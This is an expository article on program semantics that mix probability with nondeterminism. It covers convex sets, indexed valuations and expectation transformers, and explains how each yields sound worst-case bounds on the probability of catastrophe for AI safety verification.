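# Which semantics for mixed probability and nondeterminism gives sound worst-case safety bounds

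## What does a worst-case bound on catastrophe claim?

A world model is a mathematical description of how some part of the world can develop. Engineers use one to calculate the probability that a system ends in catastrophe. They can quantify some of their uncertainty. For instance, they may know that a valve of a certain make fails about once in ten thousand hours. For other uncertainties, such as what an operator will do in an unprecedented emergency, they have no probabilities they would defend. A model with both kinds of uncertainty is an imprecise world model, and it yields a range of probabilities for catastrophe instead of a single one. A worst-case safety bound is a number that the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed, however the unquantified part turns out.

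Computer scientists have studied mixtures of probability and nondeterminism since the 1990s, mostly to understand programs that flip coins and also leave some decisions open. They have proposed several semantics, or mathematical meanings, for these programs, such as convex sets of probability distributions. Two semantics can yield different bounds for the same program text. Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2025), in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, call the combination "one of the most difficult and subtle challenges in program semantics". A two-line program is enough to show the difficulty, but explaining it requires a few definitions.

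### Chance, choice and schedulers

A state is a full description of the model at one moment, such as the value of every variable in a program. A probability distribution over states assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. In a probabilistic choice, the model takes one branch with a known probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. A nondeterministic choice also has several branches, but the modeller assigns them no probabilities.

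A nondeterministic model lists possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. Many newcomers misread the term because "nondeterministic" suggests randomness in ordinary speech. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn against that reading in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They give the example of human behaviour, where a model that is both accurate and easy to inspect may be out of reach. The modeller can instead list things the person might do, some of them perhaps random in themselves, and require the safety check to succeed for each one. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The literature on AI safety usually contrasts it with Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities attached.

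Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argues that a modeller can't always spread probability evenly over the options, because not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure, or even a natural way to define "evenly". This argument is weaker for a choice between two options, where even odds are easy to define. But even odds can still give the wrong answer, as the coin example below shows.

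A scheduler is a rule that resolves every nondeterministic choice by picking an option based on what has happened so far in the run. A deterministic scheduler picks one option outright, while a randomised scheduler may pick at random, with any probabilities. Schedulers are also called adversaries, demons or policies. None of these names implies that someone in the world is plotting, and an adversary may stand for the weather or the order in which a computer happens to run its tasks. Semantics differ in how much of the past the scheduler may consult.

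Once a scheduler σ is in place, no choice remains open and the model is an ordinary random process. Write C for the set of catastrophic states and P_σ(C) for the probability that the process ends in one of them. The worst-case probability is then

p\* = sup P_σ(C), taken over all schedulers σ that the semantics allows.

The supremum p\* is the smallest number that no P_σ(C) exceeds. We use a supremum because a maximum may not exist, since there may be no single worst scheduler. For example, suppose the adversary chooses a whole number n ≥ 1, and catastrophe then occurs with probability 1 − 1/n. Every scheduler leaves some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but schedulers can bring its probability arbitrarily close to 1, so p\* is 1. Researchers in imprecise probability call p\* the upper probability of C.

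A number b is a sound bound if it is never below p\*, and a tight bound if it equals p\*. The number 1 is a sound bound for every model, but it gives no information. If a regulator permits a system only when its bound is under one in a thousand, a sound but loose bound can lead the regulator to reject a safe system, whereas an unsound number can lead it to permit a dangerous one.

A bound b requires P_σ(C) ≤ b for each scheduler σ separately, not on average over schedulers. It does not estimate how likely catastrophe is. The bound also depends on which schedulers the semantics allows, and excluding some can only lower p\* or leave it unchanged.

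### A coin and a guess

The running example comes from Zilberstein and colleagues. A program flips a fair coin and stores the result, true or false, in a variable x. An adversary sets a second variable y to true or false. Catastrophe is the event x = y. If x is a secret, y is an attacker's guess. The paper's intended uses include a similar case, a cryptographic protocol in which the chance that an adversary guesses a secret message must be negligible, whatever order the concurrent processes run in.

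Take first the version in which the flip comes first and the adversary then picks y knowing x. There are four deterministic schedulers.

| Rule for choosing y | Probability that x = y | Requires knowledge of x |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1/2 | No |
| Always false | 1/2 | No |
| Copy x | 1 | Yes |
| Opposite of x | 0 | Yes |

A randomised scheduler needs two numbers. Let a be the probability that it sets y to true when x is true, and let b be the probability that it sets y to true when x is false. Each value of x has probability 1/2, so

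P(x = y) = a/2 + (1 − b)/2.

With a = 1 and b = 0, the adversary copies the coin and the result is 1, which is the worst-case probability. With a = 0 and b = 1, the result is 0. Other choices of a and b give every value in between.

If we swap the two lines, the adversary picks y before the coin flip. The adversary then has no x to consult, so a and b must be the same number q. The formula becomes q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which equals 1/2 whatever q is. The worst-case probability therefore drops from 1 to 1/2, and the lowest probability any scheduler can reach rises from 0 to 1/2. In Zilberstein and colleagues' logic, the order with the guess first guarantees that x = y has probability exactly 1/2, while in the other order the strongest conclusion about x = y holds trivially and gives no security.

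The two programs consist of the same two commands, and neither command mentions the variable that the other sets. If both were coin flips, swapping them would change nothing. Programmers who write probabilistic models routinely rely on this property, called commutativity. Dalrymple describes its failure in structures that combine chance with nondeterminism as "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming". The failure is more serious for safety bounds, because a tool that reorders two lines that look independent could report 1/2 for a system whose true worst case is 1.

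The example also shows that assuming even odds for the adversary's choice can give the wrong answer. If a second fair coin replaces the adversary, P(x = y) is 1/2 in both orders. An analyst who put a uniform distribution on y would therefore get the right number when the adversary guesses without seeing x, but the wrong one when the adversary sees x first.

The worst case depends on what the adversary knows when it chooses. The order of the lines is only a proxy for this, since an adversary who moves second but cannot see the coin is again limited to a = b. Until a semantics specifies which values of a and b the adversary can choose, "the worst case of this program" does not refer to any number.

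### The least good is the greatest bad

Many of the tools for computing such bounds come from research on program logic, which is mostly about good outcomes. In that field, a program is correct in the "demonic" sense only if the desired property holds however the adversary resolves the choices. In methods that calculate with expected values, the demonic value is the least expected value that any scheduler can bring about. Safety analysis is about the greatest probability of a bad outcome, so a reader moving between the two fields has to keep track of whether a value is a minimum for something good or a maximum for something bad.

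Let f be 1 on safe final states and 0 on catastrophic ones. The expected value of f under a scheduler σ is the probability of ending safely, which is 1 − P_σ(C) as long as every run ends. Taking the least value over schedulers gives

inf E_σ(f) = 1 − sup P_σ(C) = 1 − p\*.

So the demonic value of safety and the worst-case probability of catastrophe each determine the other. If the coin flip comes first, the least probability of x ≠ y is 0, so p\* is 1. If the guess comes first, both are 1/2.

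A demonic calculation takes the least expected value, so applying it to the catastrophe itself gives the best case instead of the worst. Let the catastrophe be x = y, and let g be 1 exactly when it happens. If the coin is flipped first, the least expected value of g is 0, because a scheduler that always picks the opposite of x avoids the catastrophe. This is not a sound safety bound, since the probability of catastrophe is 1 if the scheduler copies x. The right calculation for g takes the greatest expected value. The literature calls this calculation angelic, although here it gives the probability of catastrophe under the worst scheduler. From here on, "bound" means an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

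### Where the demand comes from

The question was academic until some AI safety researchers began to want such numbers for AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee relative to the model. Their formal definition of a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The set may contain a single distribution, or it may be a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions, any of which the modeller thinks could be the true one. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no guarantee) to level 10. At level 9, the true probability of failure is at most the value that the verifier establishes, which is soundness as defined above. However, they define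 the sets of distributions one step at a time and do not specify how the adversary's choice at one step may depend on earlier chance events, which determines the result in the coin example.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the first programme director. The goals in its founding thesis included one mathematical framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and upper bounds on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The thesis also allowed weaker evidence, including an adversarial search for the worst way to resolve the nondeterministic variables. Such a search is useful for finding faults, but each scheduler it finds has a catastrophe probability of at most p\*, so it approaches the worst case from below. It yields a sound bound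 only with a separate proof that no worse scheduler exists.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so a dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable because many of the capabilities it was meant to build would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. Applications now start with cybersecurity, which usually involves verifying software rather than a power grid or a hospital. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, still wants upper bounds on harm and a framework that includes both kinds of uncertainty. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

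Some of the theory work has ended. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as closed the projects of Alexandra Silva, a co-author of the logic behind the coin example, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning under Knightian uncertainty. Sam Staton's Oxford project on the mathematics of probability is still active. The newest money is going to practical proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million will fund eight projects on whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. These funding choices don't show whether the semantic problem has a solution, but they do mean that ARIA, the question's most prominent sponsor, is looking to other work for nearer-term results.

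### A true bound in a false model

A bound can fail in two ways. It may not follow from the model, because the semantics or the calculation was wrong, or it may follow from a model that does not match the world. A better semantics can help only with the first kind of failure.

Suppose the coin actually lands true with probability 0.6, and the adversary picks first and always picks true. The probability of x = y is then 0.6, although the bound of 1/2 was sound and tight for the model, which assumed a fair coin. A proof checker would not have caught the error, because the reasoning was valid.

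Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of how such errors build up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is about 0.37 for an error rate of one in a thousand, which is a weak guarantee, and about 0.999 for one in a million.

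*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses whether the model contains the truth at all. It considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories may reject the correct one, but the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is certain to be at least the true probability. The paper's theorems refine this bound by weighting each theory by its plausibility given the data. For independent observations, they show that after enough data the true probability of harm is at most the one predicted by the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm. The result requires the true theory to have had some prior weight, and it does not specify how much data is enough. Taking the most pessimistic theory is the same operation as taking the worst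 scheduler, but it bounds the probability of harm in the world only if the correct theory is in the set.

A modeller can make a model more likely to cover the real system by adding nondeterminism. ARIA asked its theory teams for languages in which to "soundly over approximate" real systems, that is, to allow every behaviour the system has and possibly some it lacks. In the coin example, if the adversary can also choose the coin's bias, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the model covers the crooked coin, and the bound for the guess made first rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the bias can be anything from 0 to 1, the model covers every coin, and the bound rises to 1.

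## Why do plain sets of distributions fail to compose, and what are the two repairs?

The natural meaning for a command that mixes chance with nondeterministic choice is a function from starting states to sets of probability distributions over final states. Each set contains one distribution for each way a scheduler can resolve the choices. A command that only flips a coin gives a set with one distribution, while a command that only offers a choice between two assignments gives a set with two, each of which puts probability 1 on a single final state. The worst-case probability of catastrophe is the supremum of the probabilities that the distributions in the set assign to it.

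Programs run commands in sequence, so the semantics also needs a rule that calculates the set for "first c, then d" from the sets for c and d. The obvious rule first picks a distribution ν from the set for c. For each state s in which c may end, it then picks a distribution h(s) from the set that d gives when it starts in s. Finally, it averages the distributions h(s), weighting each by ν(s). The set for the sequence contains the results of all possible picks. The function h acts as the scheduler for d.

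### One program with two meanings

Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, show that this rule fails on a program with three commands and one variable X, which is either 0 or 1:

- **flip** sets X to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each;
- **reset** sets X to 0;
- **choose** lets the scheduler set X to 0 or to 1.

Since X has only two values, we can describe any distribution over final states by q, the probability that X ends as 1. Whatever the starting state, the set of possible values of q is {1/2} for flip, {0} for reset and {0, 1} for choose.

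The program runs flip, reset and choose in that order. To calculate its meaning we have to combine two neighbouring commands first, and it should not matter which two.

Together, reset and choose give {0, 1} from either starting state. If we put flip in front, X is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each after the flip, and h assigns a value of q to each of these two states separately. The average is 0 if both values are 0, 1 if both are 1, and 1/2 if they differ. The program's meaning is therefore {0, 1/2, 1}.

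Suppose the program starts with flip and reset instead. Together they leave X at 0 with certainty, so their set is {0}. When choose follows, h assigns a value to only one state, and that value is either 0 or 1. The program's meaning is now {0, 1}.

The distribution with q = 1/2 comes from a scheduler that sets X to the coin's result. This is allowed because schedulers may base their picks on the whole run so far. The second calculation omits this distribution because two paths lead to X = 0 after the reset, one for each result of the coin. The set {0} merges them into one state with probability 1, so h can make only one pick for both.

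Varacca's *Probability, Nondeterminism and Concurrency* (2003) gives another example, in which no command erases the coin's result outright. The program runs flip and then choose. If X is now 0, the program stops. If X is 1, the scheduler sets X again using one of two coins, which give 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.9. Combining the last two commands first gives six possible values of q: 0, 0.25, 0.45, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Combining the first two commands first gives all of these except 0.7. To reach 0.7, a scheduler has to set X to 1 whatever the flip gave, then use the 0.5 coin after one result of the flip and the 0.9 coin after the other. Both paths pass through the state X = 1, so h can't assign them different coins.

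Technically, the failure is that sequencing is not associative. Verification tools usually split a long program into parts and analyse each part separately, so under this rule the result would depend on where a tool splits the program. In both examples the largest value of q happens to be the same under either bracketing, but a bound must apply to a definite set of distributions, and here the program text does not determine one.

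### Why a better rule does not exist

To see whether a different rule for sequencing could fix this, we can use monads, which theorists use to describe effects such as chance and nondeterminism. A monad specifies what the outcome of a computation with the effect looks like, how to represent an outcome without any effect, and how to flatten two layers of the effect into one. For probability, flattening averages a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. For nondeterminism, it takes the union of a set of sets. The monad laws guarantee that sequencing is associative.

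Probability and nondeterminism are each a monad. The standard way to combine two monads into one is a distributive law, a rule that swaps the two layers and is compatible with the operations of both. Jon Beck showed in 1969 that a distributive law always yields a combined monad. For probability and nondeterminism, the law would have to turn a distribution over sets into a set of distributions.

Varacca and Winskel prove that no such law exists, using an argument they credit to Gordon Plotkin. Suppose one did exist, and let R be the set of distributions it produces from a fair coin flip between the sets {a, b} and {c, d}. The law can't depend on what the outcomes are called, so renaming them before applying it must give the same result as renaming them afterwards.

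1. Rename c to a, and d to b. Both results of the coin now lead to {a, b}, so the input is {a, b} with certainty. For such an input the law has to give exactly two distributions, "certainly a" and "certainly b". Every member of R must therefore be a mixture of a and c only, or of b and d only.
2. Rename c to b, and d to a, instead. By the same reasoning, every member of R must be a mixture of a and d only, or of b and c only.
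3. The only distributions that meet both conditions put probability 1 on a single outcome, so R contains nothing else.
4. Now rename b to a, and d to c, in the original input. The coin decides between {a} and {c}, which leaves nothing to choose, and the law has to give the fair mixture of a and c. But renaming the members of R can only produce more distributions with a single certain outcome, which is a contradiction.

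Zwart and Marsden (2020), in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws*, report that Dahlqvist and Neves strengthened Plotkin's result by showing that plain sets of distributions have no monad structure at all, whether from a distributive law or otherwise. Zwart and Marsden also extend Plotkin's argument to large classes of other effects. Varacca shows that no distributive law exists in the opposite direction either, from sets of distributions to distributions over sets. Programs with loops usually need more elaborate versions of nondeterminism, called the Hoare, Smyth and Plotkin powerdomains, and *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (2024) notes that the same argument applies to all three.

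### The coin that makes no difference

The trouble comes from a law that looks harmless. Write A ⊕p B for a program that runs A with probability p and B otherwise, and A ∪ B for one that lets the scheduler choose between A and B. Two equations seem natural:

A ⊕p A = A (idempotence)

A ⊕p (B ∪ C) = (A ⊕p B) ∪ (A ⊕p C) (distributivity)

Idempotence means that a coin makes no difference if both results lead to the same program. Distributivity means that a scheduler who chooses between B and C after the coin flip could equally well have decided beforehand what to do if the coin landed that way. Together the equations give

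A ∪ B = (A ∪ B) ⊕p (A ∪ B) = A ∪ B ∪ (A ⊕p B) ∪ (B ⊕p A).

The first step uses idempotence, and the second uses distributivity to expand the brackets. A choice between A and B must therefore already include a coin flip between them for every bias p. Plain sets violate this. If a set contains only q = 0 and q = 1, mixing it half and half with itself adds q = 1/2.

The problem can arise whenever we extend operations from single elements to sets by applying them to every combination of members. Gautam proved in 1957 that an equation still holds after this extension exactly when no variable occurs more than once on either side. In A ⊕p A = A, the variable A occurs twice on the left, so the two copies can stand for different members of the set.

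We can keep both equations and add all the mixtures, which gives convex sets, or we can give up idempotence, which gives indexed valuations.

Replacing distributivity with its mirror image, A ∪ (B ⊕p C) = (A ∪ B) ⊕p (A ∪ C), would not work for safety bounds, because it equates choosing before a coin flip with choosing after it. Mislove, Ouaknine and Worrell (2004), in *Axioms for Probability and Nondeterminism*, point out that a choice between two copies of A ⊕½ B would then equal a program that runs A with probability 1/4, runs B with probability 1/4, and otherwise lets the scheduler choose between them. If A is safe and B is catastrophic, the worst-case probability of catastrophe is 1/2 for the first program and 3/4 for the second. The guess-first version of the coin program has the same form as the first program, since each of the two guesses matches the coin with probability 1/2. Keimel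 and Plotkin (2016), in *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism*, prove that the mirror-image law, together with the usual laws for the two kinds of choice, has "no quantitative content", meaning that the numerical probabilities no longer affect which programs are equal.

### Repair by convex sets

Regina Tix and Michael Mislove independently developed the convex-set semantics around 2000, and Bart Jacobs later gave a version for ordinary sets, without the order structure that Tix and Mislove used. In this semantics every command gives a convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. To interpret a nondeterministic choice, take the union of the two options' sets and then its convex closure. If Y and Z are the two sets, the result is

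Y ∪ Z = { p·y + (1 − p)·z : y in Y, z in Z, 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 },

where ∪ now includes the closure. The rule for sequencing stays as it was: pick ν from the first command's set, pick h(s) for each state s, and average. The difference is that all the sets involved are now convex.

In the three-command example, choose now gives every q from 0 to 1, and so does reset followed by choose. With flip in front, h assigns some q₀ to the state X = 0 and some q₁ to the state X = 1, and the result is (q₀ + q₁)/2, which can again be any number from 0 to 1. In the other bracketing, flip and reset leave X at 0 with certainty, and choose then gives the whole interval, so the two bracketings agree.

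These sets are usually infinite, but a program can compute with them because a finite list of corner points describes each one. nLab's *convex powerset of distributions monad* gives the operations on these lists. A nondeterministic choice joins the two lists, and a probabilistic choice mixes every corner in one list with every corner in the other. In the example, the list for the whole program contains only q = 0 and q = 1.

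The convex sets form a monad without contradicting Plotkin's proof, because the monad comes from a weak distributive law, which satisfies all but one of the usual conditions for a distributive law. Fujii, Montacute and Hasuo explain in *Monads and Distributive Laws in Substructural Contexts (Extended Version)* (2026) that the weak law need not respect the way the probability monad represents an outcome that is certain. Plotkin's proof relies on this condition in its first step, where the input is {a, b} with certainty and the output has to consist of "certainly a" and "certainly b". The weak law gives every mixture of a and b instead, so the contradiction doesn't arise. *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws* (2021) applies the method to a more general kind of weighted combination, and obtains both the convex sets with finitely many corners and arbitrary convex sets.

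### Repair by indexed valuations

Varacca and Winskel's own solution keeps nondeterminism as it was and replaces probability distributions with indexed valuations. An indexed valuation consists of a set of indices, with a state and a weight for each index. For programs, the weights add up to 1. The construction is designed to let several indices have the same state. One can think of an index as a path through the program and of its state as what an observer sees at the end. Two indexed valuations are equal if relabelling the indices turns one into the other, ignoring entries with weight 0.

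Written as a list of (state, weight) pairs, the result of flip is [(0, 1/2), (1, 1/2)]. Flip followed by reset gives [(0, 1/2), (0, 1/2)], while reset alone gives [(0, 1)]. These last two lists represent the same ordinary distribution, but they are different indexed valuations because relabelling can't turn two entries into one. Idempotence therefore fails, since a coin flip that has no effect on the final state still adds an entry to the list.

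A command now gives a set of indexed valuations, and a nondeterministic choice is a plain union with no closure. To sequence two commands, we take an indexed valuation from the first command's set, with states xᵢ and weights pᵢ. For each index i, a choice function h picks one of the indexed valuations that the second command gives from xᵢ. We then multiply the weights in each h(i) by pᵢ and join all the lists. The crucial difference from plain sets is that h picks once per index instead of once per state.

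Take the bracketing that went wrong before. Flip and reset give [(0, 1/2), (0, 1/2)]. When choose follows, h picks 0 or 1 separately for each of the two entries. The possible results are

[(0, 1/2), (0, 1/2)], [(0, 1/2), (1, 1/2)] and [(1, 1/2), (1, 1/2)],

since the two ways of picking one 0 and one 1 differ only in their labels. The other bracketing gives the same three lists. Adding up the weights for X = 1 gives q = 0, 1/2 and 1, which are the three values that a deterministic scheduler with a full memory can reach.

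Indexed valuations avoid Plotkin's contradiction at a different point from convex sets. When both results of the coin lead to {a, b}, an ordinary distribution merges the two halves into {a, b} with certainty. An indexed valuation keeps them apart, so the condition about certain outcomes does not apply. Fujii and colleagues derive the construction from a general method they call refinement, which removes from one of the two effects the equations that prevent a distributive law.

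The drawback of indexed valuations is their very fine notion of equality. Varacca concedes that, when used to compare automata, they distinguish systems that most people would call equivalent, such as one that flips a coin and ignores the result and one that never flips it. This does little harm to a safety bound at the end of a calculation, because adding up the weights for each state then recovers an ordinary distribution. Adding them up earlier brings back the original failure if a nondeterministic choice is still to come.

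The lists can also get long. If a program flips n fair coins and erases the results, an ordinary distribution has one entry and the indexed valuation has 2ⁿ. If choose follows, a scheduler can set X to 1 on any k of these paths, so q can be any multiple of 1/2ⁿ from 0 to 1. As n grows, these values fill the interval more densely, while the convex semantics already includes the whole interval.

### Which schedulers the two semantics describe

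Besides associative composition, a correct semantics needs adequacy, which means that its sets match what can happen when the program runs. Varacca and Winskel prove an adequacy theorem for each semantics, using a small language with assignments, random assignments from finite distributions, sequencing, if-statements and binary nondeterministic choice, but no loops. Programs run step by step, and a scheduler resolves each nondeterministic choice based on the whole path so far, including all earlier random outcomes.

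**Indexed valuations.** A finite indexed valuation ν belongs to the set for a command c at a starting state σ if and only if, under some deterministic scheduler, ν lists the complete paths of the run, each with its final state and probability.

An ordinary distribution ν, or more generally a finite assignment ν of weights to states, belongs to the convex set for c at σ if and only if ν is the distribution of the final state under some randomised scheduler.

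The supremum over the set is a sound bound because the set contains every scheduler's result, and it is tight because every member of the set comes from some scheduler. In each case, "worst case" means the worst case over the schedulers named in the theorem. Whether the extra distributions in the convex sets can raise the bound is a separate question.

The proofs go by induction on the structure of the program, and sequencing is the only hard case. A path through "first c, then d" is a path r through c followed by a path through d. A scheduler for the sequence therefore splits into a scheduler for c and, for every path r through c, a separate scheduler for d. The rest is routine with indexed valuations because the indices are the paths, so the choice function h assigns to each r the result of the corresponding scheduler for d. Conversely, we can recover the schedulers from h and combine them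 into one for the sequence.

With convex sets, h has only one pick per state, but many paths may end in the same state s, and the scheduler might act differently after each. The proof averages the scheduler's results for d over these paths, weighting each path r by its probability given that c ended in s. The set for d at s is convex, so it contains this average and h can pick it. A random choice at s can therefore replace memory of how the program got there. In the example, a scheduler that sets X to 1 after one result of the erased coin and to 0 after the other has the same effect on X as a scheduler that ignores the erased coin and flips a new one. For the converse, the proof constructs a scheduler that behaves the same way after every path through c that ends in the same state.

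Varacca's thesis extends both theorems to a language with while-loops, but there they hold only approximately. For convex sets, a member ζ of the set need not be the result of any scheduler, but for every ε > 0 some randomised scheduler gives each outcome at least 1 − ε times its probability under ζ. His example for the deterministic case shows why an exact match is impossible. A scheduler can either gamble now or wait, and each round of waiting raises the probability of success, from 1/2 to 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. A scheduler that waits forever never gambles, so none succeeds with certainty, but the semantics includes certain success as a limit. If success in the gamble is the catastrophe, the bound of 1 is still tight, because the worst-case probability is itself a supremum. Loops also allow runs that never end, which semantics handle by adding further distributions to the sets.

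Recent work on concurrent programs, in which a scheduler decides which of several threads runs next, has often used convex sets. *An adequacy theorem between mixed powerdomains and probabilistic concurrency (extended version)* (2024) links these sets to a concurrent language with randomised schedulers. *Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (2025) uses convex sets because their mathematics is well understood, but notes that deterministic schedulers are more standard.

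### Indexed valuations in a working verifier

The best-developed use of indexed valuations in verification is Polaris, a logic for proving properties of concurrent programs that make random choices. Tassarotti and Harper built it on Iris, an existing logic for concurrent programs, and checked all their results in the proof assistant Coq (*A Separation Logic for Concurrent Randomized Programs*, 2018).

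One of Tassarotti and Harper's examples is an approximate counter. Operating systems count events such as memory accesses, and if many threads update one exact counter, they slow each other down. An approximate counter updates its stored value only occasionally, at random, in a way that keeps the expected value correct. Dice and colleagues designed a fast concurrent version in 2013, but Tassarotti and Harper point out that a scheduler can bias it. Each thread first draws random bits, and the number of leading zeros determines how large the counter can be before the thread stops increasing it. A scheduler can let all the threads draw their bits, pause them, and then run them in order of how many leading zeros they drew, which makes the count too high. This can happen unintentionally, because the timing of real threads can depend on their random values.

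In Tassarotti and Harper's own counter, a thread reads the current value k, capped at some maximum, and adds k + 1 to the counter with probability 1/(k + 1). The expected increase is therefore 1, whatever k was. To prove that the real concurrent code has this property, they write a simpler model in which, for each increment, the scheduler picks any k up to the maximum and the model then makes the random choice. Letting the scheduler pick k covers everything that other threads might have done to the counter in the meantime. After n increments, the smallest and largest expected values of the model's total are both n. Polaris's soundness theorem guarantees that the expected result of the real code, under any scheduler that makes it finish within a fixed number of steps, lies between the model's smallest and largest expected values.

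Polaris needed a monad for writing models that mix probability and nondeterminism and simplifying them by equations, and plain sets of distributions don't form one. It uses indexed valuations instead, partly for their clean set of equations. The Polaris paper also argues that giving up A ⊕p A = A makes sense once nondeterminism is present, because a scheduler may later act on a coin flip that looked irrelevant. The schedulers in Polaris are deterministic and can do this because they have access to the program's entire state and history.

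The equality of indexed valuations is finer than necessary for calculating bounds, so Tassarotti and Harper added a coarser relation, under which two indexed valuations are equivalent if every bounded function has the same expected value on both. They also ordered sets of indexed valuations by their largest expected values. One rule for this order lets a proof drop a computation whose result is unused, because running it first never raises the largest expected value of what follows. So although an unused coin flip still makes two programs unequal, a proof of an upper bound can leave it out.

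Their other large example yields an upper bound of the kind that safety analysis needs, though for running time. A skip list is a sorted list with a second, sparser list on top, which serves as a shortcut for searches. Each new key enters the top list with probability 1/2. If n keys are smaller than the one that a search is looking for, the expected number of comparisons is at most

1 + n/2 + 2(1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹),

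whatever order the threads inserted the keys in. For n = 100 this is about 53. The bound depends on a detail of the code. A thread flips its coin only after it has locked the place where the key will go. If it flipped the coin first, a scheduler could delay a thread that was about to put a key in both lists until another thread had put the same key in the bottom list only.

The Polaris theorem doesn't cover randomized schedulers. Tassarotti and Harper suggest handling them by replacing indexed valuations with the convex-set monad.

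## How do expectation transformers compute the bound without listing any distribution?

Convex sets and indexed valuations both describe a program by collecting everything its schedulers can produce. These collections can be very large, but a safety bound needs only one number from them. An expectation transformer calculates that number directly, starting with a value for each final state and working backward through the program one command at a time.

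The method goes back to Edsger Dijkstra's predicate transformers of the 1970s, which turn a condition on final states into the condition on initial states that guarantees it. Dexter Kozen replaced the conditions with numbers to cover probabilistic programs, and Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan added nondeterministic choice. In this literature, an "expectation" is a function that assigns each state a non-negative number or infinity. Despite the name, it is the quantity being averaged, not the average.

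### The backward rules

For a safety bound, let f be 1 on catastrophic final states and 0 on all others. For each program c, the rules below turn f into a new function of states, T_c(f). Its value at a state s should be the greatest expected value of f that any scheduler can achieve when c starts in s, which is the worst-case probability p\*. The rules come from *J-P* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2024) and apply to the probabilistic guarded command language (pGCL), a small language that McIver and Morgan's work made standard.

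| Command | Value before the command |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | f |
| x := A | f with A in place of x |
| c, then d | T_c(T_d(f)) |
| c with probability p, otherwise d | p·T_c(f) + (1 − p)·T_d(f) |
| Scheduler chooses c or d | the larger of T_c(f) and T_d(f) |
| If B then c, else d | T_c(f) where B holds, T_d(f) elsewhere |
| While B do c | the least Y that equals T_c(Y) where B holds and f elsewhere |

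The assignment rule replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it. Suppose the catastrophe is x > 10 and the command adds 3 to x. The catastrophe happens exactly when x + 3 > 10 before the command, so we replace x with x + 3 to get the value before the command. For two commands in sequence, we apply the rule for the second command first and use the result as the target for the first command.

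For a good outcome, such as ending safely, the rule for the scheduler's choice takes the smaller value instead of the larger one. The other rules don't change.

Now take the coin-guessing program, with x = y as the catastrophe. If the coin flip comes first, the last command is the guess. Setting y to true gives the value 1 when x is true and 0 when it is false, and setting y to false gives the reverse. The larger of the two is 1 whatever x is. Going back through the coin flip gives

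½·1 + ½·1 = 1.

If the guess comes first, the last command is the coin flip. Whatever y is, exactly one result of the flip matches it, so the value before the flip is ½·1 + ½·0 = ½. Going back through the guess gives the maximum of ½ and ½, which is ½. With minima instead of maxima, the result is 0 if the flip comes first and ½ if the guess does. All four numbers match those from the list of schedulers for this program.

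The first calculation averages two maxima, and the second takes the maximum of two averages. An average of maxima is never smaller than the corresponding maximum of averages. So if a random command and a nondeterministic one are adjacent and neither uses the other's variables, putting the nondeterministic one last can't lower the bound. If the real order is unknown, a tool can assume that the nondeterministic command comes last and still report a sound bound.

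### Loops

The loop "while B do c" stops if B is false, and otherwise runs c and then the whole loop again, so its value Y must satisfy the equation in the table. The equation can have many solutions. For a loop that does nothing forever, it reduces to Y = Y, which every function satisfies. The least solution is 0, which is right for a catastrophe defined on final states, because this loop never reaches one. A "liberal" version of the transformer takes the greatest solution instead, and so counts runs that never end toward the value.

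As an example, suppose a machine runs in rounds, and at the start of each round the scheduler picks one of two modes.

| Mode | Catastrophe | Safe shutdown | Another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Fast | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.6 |

If y is the worst-case probability of catastrophe while the machine is running, the loop rule gives

y = max(0.01 + 0.9y, 0.02 + 0.6y).

The solution is y = 0.1, which the scheduler reaches by always picking the slow mode. The fast mode is twice as dangerous in any one round, but always picking it leads to catastrophe with probability only 0.05, because the machine usually shuts down sooner.

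We can approach the least solution by starting with y = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. This gives 0.02, 0.032, 0.0392, 0.0453 and so on, reaching about 0.071 after ten steps and 0.090 after twenty. The nth value is the worst-case probability of catastrophe within n rounds. All these values are below 0.1, so none is a sound bound for the whole run.

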